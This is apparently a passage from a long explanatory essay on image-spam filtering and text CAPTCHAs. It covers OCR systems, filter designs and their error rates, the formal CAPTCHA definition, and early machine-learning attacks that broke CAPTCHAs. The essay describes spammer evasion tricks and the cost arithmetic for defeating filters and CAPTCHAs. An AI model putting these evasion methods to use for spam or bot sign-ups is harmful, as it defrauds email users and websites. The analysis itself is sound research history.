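By 2018, Facebook was running OCR on a scale that an email administrator in 2007 would have considered impractical. *Rosetta* (Borisyuk, Gordo and Sivakumar, 2018) described a system designed to read hundreds of millions of images a day as users uploaded them, mainly to improve search and recommendations.

Rosetta first shrinks each image to 800 pixels on its longer side. One neural network then finds the words and draws a box around each, and another reads them. The second network predicts a character or a blank at each position across the word, and the software merges repeated characters and removes the blanks. For example, it would turn "S-TT-O-CC-K" into "STOCK". Rosetta therefore doesn't have to cut a word into separate letters before reading it, unlike the older programs that spammers had confused by slicing letters apart or making them touch.

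The engineers trained the system on about 400,000 artificial images, with words in various fonts, sizes and distortions, and then on real images that people had labelled. If a system misread text with a particular kind of distortion, developers could now add examples of it to the training data instead of writing a special clean-up step like the one FuzzyOcr's developers wrote for snow.

Much of the remaining work was about speed. Borisyuk and colleagues found that a lighter network located words more than four times as fast as a standard one. They then doubled that speed, with an acceptable loss of accuracy, by considering 100 candidate boxes per image instead of 1,000.

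Small vision-language models now do this work in a single step. *LightOnOCR* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model that reads 5.71 pages a second on one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI processor. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger model from the software company LlamaIndex that reads about ten pages a second on a newer processor. Rangapur and colleagues write that compact models of this kind read plain text well but have more trouble with complicated tables and charts, a weakness that should rarely matter when filtering stock-tip spam.

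These speeds can be converted into prices by multiplying the time per page by the hourly cost of the hardware, as *DharmaOCR* (2026) does in its comparison of small OCR models with commercial services. If an H100 costs $3 an hour (an assumption for illustration), LightOnOCR would cost about $146 per million pages. The table compares this with the price of commercial services and general AI models. The accuracy scores and the prices of the general models come from *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), LlamaIndex's test of document reading.

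| Reader | Cost per million pages | Text score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| LightOnOCR on a rented H100 | About $146 | Not in this test |
| GPT-6 Luna | $1,000 | 84.7 |
| Amazon Textract or Google Vision | $1,500 | Not available here |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $65,000 | 92.7 |

Doulcet and colleagues designed their scoring so that a single critical error, such as a missing "not", should take at least ten points off an otherwise perfect page. A score of 84.7 therefore doesn't mean that the model misreads 15% of the words. A spam filter can tolerate many such critical errors, because it only has to classify the message.

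OCR still costs the defender money. In the hypothetical campaign from the previous section, a spammer paid $500 to send 25 million pictures. Reading all of them at $146 per million would cost the recipients' email providers a total of $3,650. If other rules classified four fifths of the emails first, as in Biggio and colleagues' test, the cost would fall to about $700. It might be lower still, because a short sales pitch usually contains less text than a full page and providers can recognise repeated pictures.

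These accuracy scores come from business documents and other ordinary pages, whose writers had no reason to hide the text from a machine. Cheng and colleagues' tests suggest that many of the distortions used in 2006 would no longer work, but text designed to exploit a particular model's weaknesses may still get past it, as Peng and colleagues' hidden slogans did.

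## Filters that judge the image without reading it

Random colours and sliced letters could stop OCR software from reading a spam picture, but the picture still looked different from an ordinary photograph. In 2007, several research groups built filters that relied on how spam looked and didn't need to read its words. Some checked general properties, such as the file type and colours. Others compared each picture with known spam, or searched for signs that someone had tampered with the lettering.

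### Properties of the file and its colours

Dredze and colleagues wanted a filter fast enough for a busy mail server, so they trained classifiers on simple features such as file format, file size, metadata, colours and edges. The classifiers were right 98% of the time on spam from personal mail and 89% of the time on an older public archive.

Metadata, the technical information stored alongside a file's pixels, was the most informative. It can include the number of frames, the size of the colour palette and comments left by the software that made the file. Cameras usually record their model and settings in each photograph, whereas a spam-generating program tends to write every file the same way. Scattering dots over the text changes the pixels but not necessarily the metadata, so a filter may recognise the tool that made a picture even when it can't read the message.

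Relying on such details carries a risk. *Detecting Image Spam using Visual Features and Near Duplicate Detection* (Mehta, Nangia and colleagues, 2008) lists the features in Dredze and colleagues' system by group, and 7,195 of the 7,674 describe metadata. With so many metadata features, a classifier can learn the quirks of the cameras and programs behind a small collection of images, and these may not hold for other people's mail.

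Dredze and colleagues saved time in two ways. They chose features for their speed as well as their predictive power, so a slow feature had to be especially informative to be included. Finding edges, for example, requires processing the pixels, while the file size is available immediately. They also used a decision tree, which tests one feature at a time, and extracted each feature only when the tree needed it. If the filter could classify an image from its file format and size, it did not analyse the colours.

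Colours are slower to examine, but spammers use some of them to help sell the product. In *A Discriminative Classifier Learning Approach to Image Modeling and Spam Image*, Byun, Lee and colleagues (2007) reasoned that spammers want their messages to stand out, so they measured how far a picture's main colours were from pure white, pure black or a fully saturated colour. About half of the spam had a distance below 0.13, compared with less than 3% of the legitimate pictures. Their full classifier used several such features and caught 81.5% of spam, but it wrongly flagged 5.6% of legitimate pictures. The test included only about 240 images.

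The false positive rate can't be worked out from an accuracy figure alone, such as Dredze and colleagues' 98%. If half the pictures in a test are legitimate, a filter with 2% errors overall could be blocking anywhere from none to 4% of the legitimate ones. Using 38 features, Chavda, Potika and colleagues later reached 98% accuracy with 1% false positives on part of the same collection (*Support Vector Machines for Image Spam Analysis*, 2018). At that rate, an email provider that handled a million legitimate pictures a day would wrongly flag 10,000 of them.

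### Copies of known spam

In *Filtering image spam with near-duplicate detection*, Wang, Josephson and colleagues (2007) aimed for far fewer errors by exploiting how spammers made their pictures. A spammer designed one advertisement as a template, and a program then made a slightly different version for each recipient. Random noise made almost every picture unique (Cosoi, 2006, *The medium or the message?*), but the versions still looked alike.

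The system therefore needs another method, such as a honeypot or a user report, to catch one copy before it can search for similar pictures.

Wang (2012), in *Similarity Search with Multimodal Data*, describes how three filters make the comparison. The colour filter divides all possible colours into 64 groups and records the share of pixels in each. The layout filter turns the picture grey and keeps 16 numbers that describe its broad pattern of light and dark. The edge filter counts how many edges run in each of 36 directions. Each filter then measures the distance between two pictures X and Y by adding up the differences between their numbers:

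d(X, Y) = |X₁ − Y₁| + |X₂ − Y₂| + … + |Xₙ − Yₙ|.

Suppose a spam image of the words "hot stock tip" is 90% white and 10% black. If the spammer scatters red dots over 2% of it, all on the white background, the colour filter measures a distance of 0.02 for the lost white and 0.02 for the new red, or 0.04 in total. The largest possible distance is 2, so this is a close match. A scanned letter that is 92% white and 8% black is also 0.04 from the original image, so it matches just as closely.

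The filter needs a threshold to decide what counts as a copy. Wang set it using 100,000 legitimate pictures, reasoning that their appearance changes less over time than that of spam. When the system learns of a new spam picture, each filter measures the distance from it to the closest legitimate picture and uses that as the threshold. Only pictures closer to the spam picture than this count as copies.

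This largely sets the false positive rate in advance. If a new legitimate picture comes from the same source as the 100,000, the chance that it is closer to the spam than all of them is 1 in 100,001, or about 0.001%. That is the expected false positive rate for one filter and one known spam picture, whatever the spam looks like.

Wang tested the system on 1,071 spam pictures in 178 batches, each made from one template, and on 10 million photographs from Flickr. The filters received one picture from each batch and had to find the rest.

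| Rule for calling a picture spam | Spam caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Colour filter matches | 84.7% | 0.087% |
| Layout filter matches | 82.3% | 0.024% |
| Edge filter matches | 81.6% | 0.064% |
| Any filter matches | 96.1% | 0.173% |
| All three match | 63.6% | 0% |
| At least two match | 88.9% | 0.00072% |

Requiring matches from two filters gave only 72 false positives among the 10 million photographs, while catching more spam than any single filter. The filters tend to make different mistakes, so a photograph that shares a spam picture's colours rarely also shares its layout or edges.

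False positives add up as the system adds templates. The rate of 0.00072% is the total for all 178 batches. If errors grew in proportion, a system with 10,000 templates would block about 0.04% of photographs. Wang suggested removing templates that hadn't matched anything for a while, which would limit the growth.

The detection rate is also somewhat inflated, because Wang left out spam that didn't belong to a batch, which the system couldn't have caught. Within the batches, the results depended on how much the spammer had changed. The two-match rule caught 96.4% of pictures that the spammer had only shifted on the page, 63.7% when the spammer had also varied the font and the colours of the letters and background lines, and 40% in a small group with different wording.

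All three filters together took less than 50 milliseconds per picture, which was slower than Dredze and colleagues' filter but much faster than the OCR of the time. The data for one known spam picture took up 476 bytes, so mail servers could easily share it.

Mehta and colleagues tried to group pictures by their template. Their program first shrinks every picture to 100 by 100 pixels, which removes much of the fine noise. It then describes each pixel with seven numbers: two for its position, three for its colour and two for the texture around it. Finally, it approximates the whole picture as a mixture of four overlapping regions:

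f(p) = α₁f₁(p) + α₂f₂(p) + α₃f₃(p) + α₄f₄(p).

Here p is the seven numbers that describe a pixel. Each f describes one region of the picture as a bell-shaped distribution around a typical position, colour and texture, and each α is that region's share of the picture. For a black headline on a white page, one region might describe the headline and the others the page. A few stray dots barely affect any of these regions.

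To compare two pictures P and Q, the program calculates

D(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where M is the average of the two mixtures and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. D is zero for identical mixtures and rises as they diverge. The program repeatedly merges the closest pictures with the same label, spam or legitimate, and stops when the remaining clusters are too far apart. A new picture gets the label of the nearest cluster. If no cluster is near enough, the program can ask a person to decide.

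The program put 24% of 1,004 pictures from Wang's collection in the wrong cluster. Many of these errors came from merging batches that also looked similar to the researchers, and they are less serious because a filter would block spam from either batch. But early tests on a broader mix of pictures gave weak results. Mehta and colleagues had expected this because the method cannot classify a picture unlike any it has already processed.

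For unfamiliar pictures, they trained a more conventional classifier on colour, texture and shape. Its accuracy was almost 98%, over six percentage points higher than Dredze and colleagues achieved in a comparable test. They didn't report a false positive rate for either method.

Near-duplicate detection suits large email providers because they receive many copies of each template and can protect all their users once they recognise one. Yahoo's patent *Filter for blocking image-based spam* describes a version that compares the shapes of the text and uses machine learning to determine which parts of a picture's signature matter most.

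### Distortion as a sign of spam

Spammers distorted their text to defeat OCR. In *Image Spam Filtering Using Visual Information*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2007) proposed treating that distortion as evidence of spam. Their filter converts the image to pure black and white, then checks for broken or merged characters and for noise around the letters.

A clean picture of "hot stock tip" has twelve separate patches of ink. If a spammer draws a thin line in the background colour through all the letters, that number roughly doubles. If the letters run into each other, the patches are fewer and wider, and a speckled background might add hundreds of tiny ones. The filter only has to detect that the patches don't look like ordinary print, which it can do without identifying the letters.

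OCR can read clean letters, but when a spammer damages them enough to stop OCR, the broken patches that confuse it are often easy for the filter to detect.

Spammers can get around the filter with tricks that leave the letters intact, such as changing only the border or cutting a picture into separate files that the email program reassembles. Wavy lines of text and unusual fonts may also keep each letter in one piece. Moving letters up and down does not break them either, but that distortion did the least to stop OCR in the SpamAssassin tests by Biggio and colleagues, so OCR and damage detection complement each other to some extent. If a spammer blends the words into the broad shapes of a photograph, there may be no distinct letters for either method to examine.

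There is less evidence for this approach than for the others. In this paper and in *Image Spam Filtering by Content Obscuring Detection* (2007), the researchers described their tests as preliminary and used their own collection of spam. Fumera, Roli and colleagues (2008) then used their measures of damaged text as features in a classifier. On pictures from two collections of real email, this worked better than general image features alone. It is probably the more sensible use of the idea, since damaged text is only weak evidence of spam.

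### Flyers, logos and screenshots

None of these researchers reported separate error rates for the legitimate pictures that most resemble spam. But we can estimate from how the filters work where they would be likely to make errors.

If someone scans a photocopied flyer for a village fair and emails it to the neighbours, the image may contain specks, broken letters and touching letters left by the photocopier, which are the signs that Biggio and colleagues' filter detects. The flyer's bold black text on white paper would also score as conspicuous under Byun and colleagues' measure. A near-duplicate filter would probably let the flyer through unless it resembled a known spam picture.

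Company logos are more dangerous for near-duplicate filters because fraudsters copy them, as they did in the wave of spam that began in late 2011. If a filter learned a logo from a fraudulent email, it could start blocking the company's genuine mail. Wang's method avoids this if the logo is among its legitimate pictures. The distance from the copied logo to the nearest legitimate picture is then zero, so no image can be close enough to count as a copy. But the 100,000 legitimate pictures came from photo-sharing sites and a stock photo collection, which are unlikely to include many logos.

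A screenshot full of text has clean letters, so it should pass the test for distortion. A filter based on simple properties is more likely to mistake it for spam, because it has sharp edges, large areas of flat colour and no camera information, much like spam images.

The calculation behind Wang's thresholds is also less reliable for screenshots, because it depends on new pictures resembling the legitimate ones in the system's collection. A screenshot of black text on white may be closer to a stock advertisement than any of 100,000 photographs are. The rate of 72 errors in 10 million is therefore a poor guide to how often the system would err in an office where people frequently email screenshots.

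Developers could reduce the harm from such mistakes by having these filters only add points to an email's spam score, as SpamAssassin does with OCR, but the filters would then catch less spam.

### The cost of changing a picture

Mehta and colleagues criticised features like those of Dredze and colleagues as easy for spammers to change. A spammer can save a file in another format or strip its metadata, and recipients won't notice.

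Chavda and colleagues tested a stronger version of this objection. They extracted the content of real spam pictures and laid it over legitimate ones, giving the result many of the properties of an ordinary photograph. Even though they had trained their classifier on examples of the new spam, its accuracy fell from 98% to 68% and its false positive rate rose from 1% to 38%. More training data of the same kind might therefore not have solved the problem.

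They didn't measure how well people or OCR could read the text over a photograph. If the text was clear enough for recipients to read, OCR might have caught some of the spam that the classifier missed.

Mehta and colleagues accepted that spammers could start using more photographs, but argued that designing a completely different picture for each email would be expensive, so there would still be many near-duplicates to find.

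The spammer in the earlier hypothetical campaign made $4,500 by sending 25 million clear pictures. Suppose filters now block each template after its first 100,000 copies. To send as many pictures with the same results, the spammer needs 250 templates, and the campaign breaks even if each one costs $18. Paying a designer for every template would probably wipe out the profit.

But a program could lower that cost by placing the same text over a different photograph each time, much as Chavda and colleagues did. The colours, layout and edges would then vary between copies, and Wang's filters might no longer recognise them. The argument from cost therefore depends on how cheaply spammers can automate the design, as well as how quickly filters learn.

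In 2007, spammers' need to keep their messages readable seems to have helped the filters. Wang found that spammers usually made conservative changes for this reason. As a result, the filters often caught variations they weren't specifically designed to handle.

### The shortage of legitimate pictures

Researchers could collect image spam from their own inboxes, but legitimate pictures were harder to get because few people want to publish their private mail. The Enron collection, which Fumera and colleagues had used for their OCR study, contained no attachments. Byun and colleagues found only 288 legitimate pictures in a large public collection of email from 2005, so they added stock photographs and results from Google image searches for "sports", "baby", "maps and directions" and "cartoons".

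The choice of legitimate pictures matters because a filter can distinguish a stock tip from a photograph of a baby much more easily than from a screenshot of a spreadsheet. Mehta and colleagues acknowledged that this choice could have a "big impact" on the results, and that every group, including their own, had used different legitimate pictures. Theirs included logos, cartoons and some pictures with text, which probably made the test more realistic than one with photographs alone.

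Their comparison with OCR was less fair. They ran Tesseract on each picture and called it spam if the program found more than two characters. This rule was about 80% accurate, but it ignores what the words are and would block almost any legitimate screenshot. The result is weak evidence of how well filters work when they search the extracted text for signs of spam.

Randomised copies can also inflate a classifier's test score. Wang's batches contained six pictures on average. If researchers randomly assign 80% of the pictures to training and the rest to testing, a test picture from a batch of six has a more than 99.9% chance of having at least one other picture from its batch in the training set. Removing identical files doesn't prevent this, because the pictures in a batch differ slightly. The classifier may then score well partly by matching old templates, and do worse when spammers introduce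 new ones.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2011), in *A survey and experimental evaluation of image spam filtering techniques*, compared several of the proposed methods on real, publicly available data. Testing them on the same pictures ranks them more fairly than comparing scores from different private collections, but public data can't show how often each method would block the kinds of legitimate pictures that people keep private.

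Later researchers kept using much the same material. *Phishing Image Spam Classification Research Trends* reviewed more than 50 articles published between 2006 and 2020 and found that the most common sources were personal collections, Dredze and colleagues' pictures, and SpamArchive. In 2018, Chavda and colleagues still took their real spam from collections that other researchers had assembled by 2008.

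## The CAPTCHA as a security assumption about machine reading

Websites were using distorted text to keep programs out several years before spammers used it to get past filters.

### Rigged polls and free email accounts

In November 1999, the technology site Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. To stop people from voting twice, the site recorded each voter's IP address, which identifies an internet connection. Students at Carnegie Mellon University got around this with programs that voted thousands of times, and students at MIT wrote their own the next day. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other school had fewer than 1,000. Companies that offered free email had a similar but more costly problem, because programs were opening thousands of accounts every minute.

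The idea of testing for a human visitor is older than the poll. In the 1997 manuscript *Verification of a human in the loop*, Naor proposed that websites ask each user to solve a problem that people find easy but that the best programs often get wrong. Naor also discussed using such tests against junk mail. The search engine AltaVista built the first practical system, to stop programs from registering web pages with it. It used slightly distorted characters and worked well, although its designers meant to defeat only off-the-shelf OCR software.

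A group that included Luis von Ahn and Manuel Blum introduced the CAPTCHA in 2000. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing Test to Tell Computers and Humans Apart". In Alan Turing's original test, a human judge questions a person and a computer and tries to work out which is which, whereas a CAPTCHA uses a program as the judge.

Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues formally defined the test in *CAPTCHA* (2003). They credited Naor with some of the crucial ideas but pointed out that his manuscript contained neither a concrete test nor a definition.

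### Alpha, beta and eta

The definition uses three numbers between 0 and 1. Alpha (α) is the share of people who must be able to pass, beta (β) is how often each of them must pass, and eta (η) is the success rate above which a program counts as breaking the test.

Suppose α is 0.95, β is 0.9 and η is 0.1. Then at least 95% of people must pass more than 90% of the time. If a program passes more than 10% of the time, it must be possible to use it to solve a hard AI problem.

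Only experiments with people can establish α and β, and the results depend on who takes part. For example, a test that requires people to tell colours apart will have a low β for colour-blind people. May (2005) warned in *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA*, a note for the web standards body W3C, that visual tests were a major problem for people who are blind, have low vision or have a learning disability such as dyslexia. A website that accepts an α of 0.95 may shut out one person in twenty.

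Eta depends on what counts as a hard AI problem. Von Ahn and colleagues describe a problem as a set of questions, a rule for drawing them at random, and a correct answer f(x) for each question x. With distorted text, x is a picture and f(x) is the word in it. A program A solves the problem if it answers within a time limit τ and

Pr[A(x) = f(x)] ≥ δ,

where δ (delta) is the required success rate. The problem is hard if no current program can do this and AI researchers agree that it would be difficult to write one.

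"Hard" refers to the opinion of experts at a particular time. Von Ahn and colleagues explained that nobody could prove a CAPTCHA impossible for machines to pass, because if the brain is a kind of program, then a program that passes already exists.

The last part of the definition is a reduction, a method for turning any program B that passes the test into a program that solves the hard problem:

if B's success rate is greater than η, then Pr[Aᴮ(x) = f(x)] ≥ δ.

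Here Aᴮ is a program A that can use B as a component, as long as the whole process finishes within the time limit. For a simple reading test, the reduction is trivial. A passes the distorted word to B and returns B's answer, so η and δ are equal.

The paper's other example, MATCHA, needs a nontrivial reduction. This test shows two pictures and asks whether the second is a distorted version of the first. If the pictures match, a "yes" passes and a "no" fails. If they don't match, a "yes" fails and a "no" leads to another round. A program that always answers "yes" passes whenever the first pair matches, which is half the time.

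Now suppose program B is very good at MATCHA, and we want to use it to identify the original of a distorted picture. We can compare the distorted picture with every original in the collection, keep those for which B answers "yes", and choose one of them at random. If there are n originals, the paper proves that this finds the right one with a probability of at least

η / (1 + 2n(1 − η)).

With 100 originals and a B that passes 99% of the time, the probability is at least 0.33, compared with 0.01 for a random guess. But if B passes only 60% of the time, the guaranteed minimum falls below 0.01, which is worse than guessing. The proof therefore applies to programs that do very well at MATCHA, and shows little about mediocre ones that might still cause problems for a website.

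### The win-win argument

Von Ahn and colleagues argued that a CAPTCHA would be useful even if someone broke it. The argument has four premises:

1. Most people can pass the test.
2. Anyone with a program that passes can use it to solve a particular AI problem.
3. No current program solves that problem.
4. A solution would be useful.

A CAPTCHA lets a website tell people from programs as long as no program can pass it, and anyone who writes a program that does pass has solved a useful problem. Much of cryptography relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, but a fast factoring method would be useful mainly for breaking codes.

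The paper suggests several uses for programs that recognise distorted images. Copyright owners could find altered copies of their pictures online, and museum curators could identify a painting from a photograph. The paper also presents a way to send secret messages by choosing which ordinary pictures to send, which would work even if a censor distorted every picture in transit. A program that recognises distorted text might also help a spam filter read the stock tips in image spam.

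How useful the solution is depends on how general it is. A program that passes a reading test has only been shown to read words with that test's distortions, and it may rely on some quirk of the test. The designers of Yahoo's CAPTCHA acknowledged that they had no proof that a program able to pass it could read other kinds of distorted text. When Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik wrote a program that passed about 80% of the time, the designers had to rely on the pair's own judgement that it advanced text recognition more generally.

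The argument also assumes that other people learn about the solution. Researchers publish their programs, but a spammer who can open thousands of email accounts has good reason to keep the method secret. In that case, the website loses its protection without any benefit to AI research. An attacker can also get past the test without writing a better program, by paying people to type the answers.

Even if the win-win argument holds, the benefits go to different people. Yahoo wanted to keep programs from opening accounts, and better text recognition elsewhere would not make up for many fake accounts. The argument is a good reason for researchers to design and attack CAPTCHAs, but site owners can't conclude from it that a CAPTCHA will last.

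"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" notes that researchers had eventually solved most AI problems that were precisely stated and publicised, such as chess. A CAPTCHA's designer has to state a problem precisely and publicise it, so site owners had reason to expect that programs would eventually solve CAPTCHAs too.

### Why the workings must be public

The "Public" in the name means that an attacker may know exactly how the test works. *Telling Humans and Computers Apart Automatically* (von Ahn, Blum and Langford, 2004) describes this as a security guarantee that the test should be difficult for a program even if the program's author has all the test's code and data. The website hides only the random choices behind each question, such as the word it drew and the distortion it applied.

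For example, a test might display six pictures of a horse from a large database of labelled photographs and ask what they show. A program in 2004 could not recognise a horse reliably, but with the database it could look up the pictures and copy the label. The paper therefore does not count this test as a CAPTCHA. If the website randomly distorted each picture first, a simple search would no longer find the original, and the program would have to recognise the horse.

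The 2003 paper gives a similar example with text. The tester picks a paragraph either from a secret book or from a text-generating program, and asks whether it makes sense. Such a test might have worked at the time, but anyone who obtained the book could pass without any advance in AI.

The win-win argument therefore depends on openness, since someone who breaks the test by stealing a database solves no useful problem. Openness also lets experts look for weaknesses, so their failure to break the test is better evidence that it is hard. Cryptographers likewise publish an encryption method and keep only the key secret.

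Site owners have different incentives, because keeping the details of a test secret may delay attackers, which helps a company that is already losing accounts to bots. Spam filter developers faced the same choice. SpamAssassin's public code let outsiders check and improve the filter, but also let spammers test their messages before sending them.

### Repeating the test

A website can make up for a weak test by using it more than once. If a program passes 10% of the time, requiring two passes in a row cuts its success rate to 1%. People who pass 90% of the time still get through 81% of the time.

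As programs improve, a website has to require more passes in a row to stop them, which turns away more people. Suppose people pass 90% of the time and a program passes 60% of the time. If the website requires five passes in a row, people succeed with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and the program with probability 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. The website stops most attempts by the program, but it also turns away 41% of people, who have to start again.

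The program can also try again when it fails. At a success rate of 8%, it needs about 13 attempts for each account it opens. Unless the website limits the number of attempts, repetition may be a greater burden on its customers, who can get bored or annoyed, than on the attacker.

Von Ahn and colleagues give a more forgiving rule, under which a user takes m tests and gets in by passing more than k of them. Someone who passes a single test with probability p then gets in with probability

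Σ C(m, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k + 1 to m,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose which i tests the user passes. The table applies this to the same person and program. The last column is for someone who can pass only half the time, perhaps because of low vision.

| Rule | Person who passes 90% of single tests | Program that passes 60% | Person who passes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 90% | 60% | 50% |
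| Five in a row | 59% | 8% | 3% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 92% | 34% | 19% |
| At least 16 of 20 | 96% | 5% | 0.6% |

Twenty tests separate the typical person from the program very well. But if each test takes ten seconds, opening an email account requires more than three minutes of reading distorted words. Repetition also does not raise α. The person in the last column goes from a reasonable chance of getting in to almost none, well below the program's chance.

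The number of tests needed grows roughly in proportion to

ln(1/ε) / (β − η)²,

where ε is the error rate the website will accept, both for people it turns away and for programs it lets in. Here η is the program's success rate on a single test. A stricter error rate is fairly cheap because it enters through a logarithm. A smaller gap between people and programs is expensive because it enters as a square, so halving the gap requires about four times as many tests.

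If the program improves from 60% to 85%, for example, keeping both error rates at 5% would take more than 400 tests, or over an hour at ten seconds each. Once the program matches people, their scores won't distinguish them, however many tests they take. If the program does better than people, any rule that demands more correct answers will exclude more people than programs.

### Why a longer key has no equivalent in reading

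The paper compared its assumption about reading with the one behind RSA, a widely used encryption method. An RSA key contains the product of two large primes. Multiplying the primes is easy, but breaking the key by factoring means recovering them from the product, which takes an enormous amount of computing if the number is long enough.

CAPTCHAs and RSA both rely on problems that nobody has yet found a practical way for a computer to solve. But RSA can't tell people from programs, because people are far worse than computers at factoring. *Can Hard AI Problems Foil Internet Interlopers?*, an early account of the research, explained that hard AI problems have the advantage of being easy for most people to solve.

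The 2003 paper's example of such a problem was factoring a 1024-bit number, which has about 309 digits. The paper treated the problem's safety as temporary, and mentioned a proposed machine that could factor such a number for about ten million dollars in materials. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reported that Stephen Weis of Anthropic had factored an 896-bit number with an AI model's help, and that Weis now considers 1024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations with large collections of AI processors.

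People who use RSA can respond by choosing a longer key. *New RSA number factored* (2026) estimates that an 862-bit key offers 74 bits of security and a 2048-bit key 107. Each additional bit of security doubles the attacker's work, so the longer key is about 8.6 billion (2³³) times as hard to break. Using it takes the user's computer only a tiny fraction of a second longer. A longer key works against an attacker who only has more processors, but it would fail if someone found a fundamentally faster way to factor or built a large enough quantum computer.

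Adding distortion to a CAPTCHA makes it harder for people as well as programs, and not necessarily more so for programs. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that AI problems have no equivalent of key length in cryptography, and suggested repeating the test as a rough substitute. Repetition is reasonable while people read distorted text much better than programs do, but adding more tests can't restore that advantage if it disappears.

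They also suggested that hard AI problems might be a safer assumption than factoring, since someone might build a quantum computer. So far, factoring has been the safer assumption. AI models can read most ordinary distorted text, whereas conventional computers still could not break 2048-bit keys when Ivezic wrote in September 2026.

### What a later break can expose

CAPTCHAs have one advantage over encryption. A user has to answer within a short time, so a program written in 2005 can't vote in a poll that closed in 2003. Encrypted messages may need to stay secret for decades, and an attacker can save a copy now and wait for a better method. Security researchers call this "harvest now, decrypt later", and *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum* (Grover, Haile and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a reason to replace vulnerable encryption early. Switching to a longer key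 protects new messages, but not copies that an attacker has already saved.

This advantage is smaller if the website doesn't know when its CAPTCHA was broken. If a spammer secretly used a program that solved it for a year before anyone noticed, the site can't assume that the accounts opened that year belong to people.

Still, a website that discovers that programs can pass its test can switch to a different one, and the authors saw this as an important advantage of CAPTCHAs. A replacement is hard to find because it has to be easy for people and hard for programs, and the website also needs software that can generate endless new questions with known answers. Distorted text meets this last requirement unusually well, because a program can pick a word, draw it and warp the picture without being able to read the result.

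Other subjects were less promising even in 2003. Researchers wanted a test based on understanding text, partly because people who can neither see nor hear can't take a test that relies on pictures or sound. But programs were about as bad at writing sensible paragraphs as at recognising them, so they couldn't produce the questions. Logic puzzles had a similar problem. One well-known set asks the solver to spot what distinguishes two groups of drawings, and programs were already better at it than people.

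## How machines learned to pass CAPTCHAs, and what replaced reading tests

Under the definition of a CAPTCHA, a website can choose how often a program may pass. In *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, Chellapilla and Simard (2004) proposed that people should pass more than 80% of the time and programs less than 0.01% of the time (once in 10,000 attempts).

The second figure is so low because failure costs a program almost nothing. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. An attacker who would otherwise pay a person h for each solution saves money with the program if

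c/p < h, which means p > c/h.

Suppose a person charges one cent to solve a CAPTCHA and each attempt by a program costs a ten-thousandth of a cent. The program is cheaper if it passes more than once in 10,000 attempts.

Some CAPTCHAs missed this target even against random guessing. Yahoo's CAPTCHA used about 600 English words as answers, so a random guess would succeed once in 600 attempts, about 17 times as often as the target allows. Yan and El Ahmad (2011), in *Captcha Robustness*, still described 0.01% as a commonly accepted goal, together with a human pass rate of at least 90%. Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011), in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, called the 0.01% goal too ambitious and counted a CAPTCHA as broken once a program solved it 1% of the time.

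### Finding the letters and recognising them

Yahoo's test showed a single distorted word on a cluttered background. In *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, Mori and Malik reported that their program read 176 of 191 such pictures correctly (92%), taking a few seconds for each. They adapted general methods for recognising objects, which find the parts of an object and then check how they fit together. A harder version overlaid ten words in pairs and required users to identify any three. The program passed it 33% of the time, about what you would expect if it read each word correctly 70% of the time (0.7³ = 0.34).

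Chellapilla and Simard wanted a method that would work on many different CAPTCHAs, and they tested theirs on six then in use. For each one, they wrote a short routine to find the characters (segmentation), then trained a neural network to identify them (recognition).

| CAPTCHA | Pictures with all characters found | Characters recognised, once found | Average length | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
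| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 7 | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 5 | 47.8% |
| Yahoo, second version | 58.4% | 95.2% | 5 | 45.7% |
| Yahoo, first version | 56.2% | 90.3% | 4.8 | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 6.23 | 4.9% |
| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 6.5 | 4.9% |

To pass the test of Mailblocks, an email service, the program had to find the characters and then recognise all seven of them:

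0.888 × 0.959⁷ = 0.888 × 0.746 = 0.662.

Even the lowest pass rate, 4.9%, is nearly 500 times the target. An attacker would need about 20 attempts for each success.

The program's 34.4% on Yahoo's first version is far below Mori and Malik's 92%, probably in part because Chellapilla and Simard chose not to use the list of 600 possible words. They left it out so they could compare all the systems on equal terms.

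The network recognised between 82% and 96% of the characters, depending on the system, but the routine's success at finding them ranged from 10% to 95%. The simple routine succeeded only 10% of the time on Google's system because the letters followed a curved line and often touched. The program would have passed Google's test 48% of the time (0.893^6.5) if the routine had always found the characters, but only 10% of the time if recognition had been perfect and the routine unchanged.

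Segmentation mattered less on the weakest systems. On Mailblocks, the program failed more often because it misread characters than because it couldn't find them. Chellapilla and Simard's results show that the difficulty of segmentation distinguished the strong CAPTCHAs from the weak ones.

Finding letters is difficult because a program has to reject everything that isn't a letter. Once it has located a character, it only has to choose among a few dozen possibilities. While searching, it also encounters pieces of line, halves of letters and fragments of two neighbouring letters, and no training set can cover them all. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly. If eight of 20 candidate shapes are real characters, there are 125,970 ways to pick eight.

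Chellapilla and Simard therefore recommended adding arcs that looked like parts of letters, and Microsoft used a similar design for Hotmail registrations.

### Forty-four people against a neural network

If segmentation provided most of the security, designers needed to know whether distorting each letter added anything. *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005) tested this with 44 employees of a large software company. The employees typed in single characters that were warped or covered with arcs, and a neural network classified characters of the same kinds. Each character came in its own box, so the task required no segmentation.

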